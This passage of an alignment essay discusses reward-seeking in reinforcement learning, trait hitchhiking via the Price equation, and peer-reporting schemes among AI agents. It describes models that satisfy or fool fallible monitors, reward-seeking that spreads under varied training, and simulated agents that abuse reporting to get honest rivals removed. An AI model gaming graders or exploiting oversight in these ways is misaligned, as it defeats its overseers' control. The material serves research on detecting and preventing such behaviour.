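Convincing a model that someone is always watching is probably not a reliable way to make it behave well. The belief could restrain a reward-seeking model, much as the belief that God sees everything restrains some people, but a capable model would often be able to tell that the claim was false. Even a model that believed it would try to satisfy the monitor, which can be mistaken or easy to fool. Similarly, an employee whose company scans messages for rude language might stay polite in those messages while learning which words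 the scanner misses.

A developer could adapt the method from the o3 experiments to test for internalization directly. She could train one copy of a chatbot on documents saying that managers read its notes about employees, and another on documents saying that nobody does, then compare the notes. If the second copy's notes were much ruder, the chatbot's politeness would depend on someone reading them. Equally polite notes would be encouraging, but the developer would also need to check that each copy treated its documents as true.

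### Which traits spread in training?

Predicting which traits training will strengthen would be better still. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to compare and test these quantities instead of arguing about what training probably does.

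The basic idea resembles natural selection, in which a trait spreads if the animals that have it leave more offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w.

Here z is the trait, w is how strongly selection favors each reply, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to rise together. Suppose a model writes 100 notes, half of them tactful. It thinks about its grader while writing ten of the tactful notes and four of the blunt ones, which is 14% of all the notes. If training gives tactful notes twice the weight of blunt ones, the share written with the grader in mind becomes (2 × 10 + 4) / 150, or 16%. The developer rewarded only tact, but thinking about the grader became more common because it occurred more often in the tactful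 notes.

*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a small simulation trained with GRPO. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared in any action could not spread, however useful it might have been.

A trait's starting frequency and its advantage therefore both matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's habits before reinforcement learning gave some indication of its later behavior, but that their frequency could change dramatically. Adding each habit's average advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. The developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, including unnecessary formatting.

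A rare habit can still become a problem. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of replies and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.01. It will reach half of all replies after about 460 rounds. If it had started at 0.01%, it would need about 925 rounds, only twice as many. A developer who looked for reward-seeking before reinforcement learning and found almost none could easily conclude, wrongly, that it would stay rare.

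*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The framework from van der Weij and colleagues makes a similar prediction when the total amount of training stays the same. A habit that helps only with congratulatory notes is reinforced only when the language model practices writing them. If 1,000 rounds are split evenly between two kinds of task, that habit gets 500 rounds of practice, but with 100 kinds of task it gets only ten. Asking "what will the grader want here?" can help with every task, so it gets all 1,000. In the simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

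This is a problem for the template, because varied training is also the obvious way to teach a model that different settings have different norms. But like reward-seeking, sincerely trying to work out what people want is useful across many tasks. If graders always rewarded what people wanted, the two strategies would score equally well, and whichever was more common at the start would be more likely to prevail. When a grader makes a mistake that a model can predict, reward-seeking has the advantage. Varied training may therefore do less harm when graders are accurate, though none of this research tests that directly.

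Some graders aren't designed to judge behavior as people would. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts selection by people with training in a sandbox, a closed test environment where a program checks only whether the model completed its task. People might approve of closing a sale in most situations but disapprove if the customer had just said he couldn't afford it. The program would reward the sale in both cases. Human sanctions depend on the situation, and a model trained mostly in such sandboxes gets no feedback that reflects this.

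Selection continues after training. *Alignment by Socialization* notes that customers tend to give their next job to the copy of a model that completed the last one, and that platforms cut off copies that break their rules. These sanctions are closer to the way people treat one another than a training reward is, but they apply only to behavior that the customer or the platform can observe.

### Agents that watch one another

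If developers can't count on models to internalize norms, they can try to observe more of the models' behavior. People can't supervise thousands of AI agents individually, but the agents could report one another. Informal enforcement among people works in much the same way, since it can come from a peer rather than a boss, as when someone jokes about a teammate's rude message.

Ye and Steinhardt tested this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and fishing from a shared lake. In the simplest arrangement, any report led to the removal of the agent it named. Badly behaved agents exploited this to get rid of honest competitors, a machine version of antisocial punishment, even when nobody had trained or instructed them to. In two of the three simulations, some of these agents made the system nearly useless, because it removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest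 ones.

Having a second model check each report helped in every setting. Removing anyone who made an invalid report was less dependable, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes too. Ye and Steinhardt recommend keeping track of how reliable each agent's reports have been over time, and making the penalty grow with each further false report. In their best overall design, an agent's reliability is

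(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is its number of valid reports, f is its number of false ones, and k sets how severe the penalty is. With k = 3, an agent with five valid reports and one false one has a reliability of 7/11, or 0.64, close to the 0.67 that every agent starts with. An agent with five of each has only 7/53, or 0.13, and the system will largely ignore it. The penalty is a loss of influence, so a false report never leads directly to the agent's removal.

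This is a graded sanction of the kind that Ostrom admired, lenient at first and much harsher for repeat offenders. A system that forgot each agent's past could not escalate penalties this way. This design finished first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and opponent, although no design was best in all of them. Ye and Steinhardt caution that their agents were simply good or bad, and that a sophisticated opponent might try to mislead the model that checks the reports.

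Better reporting also can't fully replace internalization. Byrnes observes that it is extremely hard to get anything done in an institution that treats everyone as a potential thief, and that human institutions don't have to because most people follow most norms without being forced. If every agent were a reward-seeker, the agents that file reports and the models that check them would also need watching.
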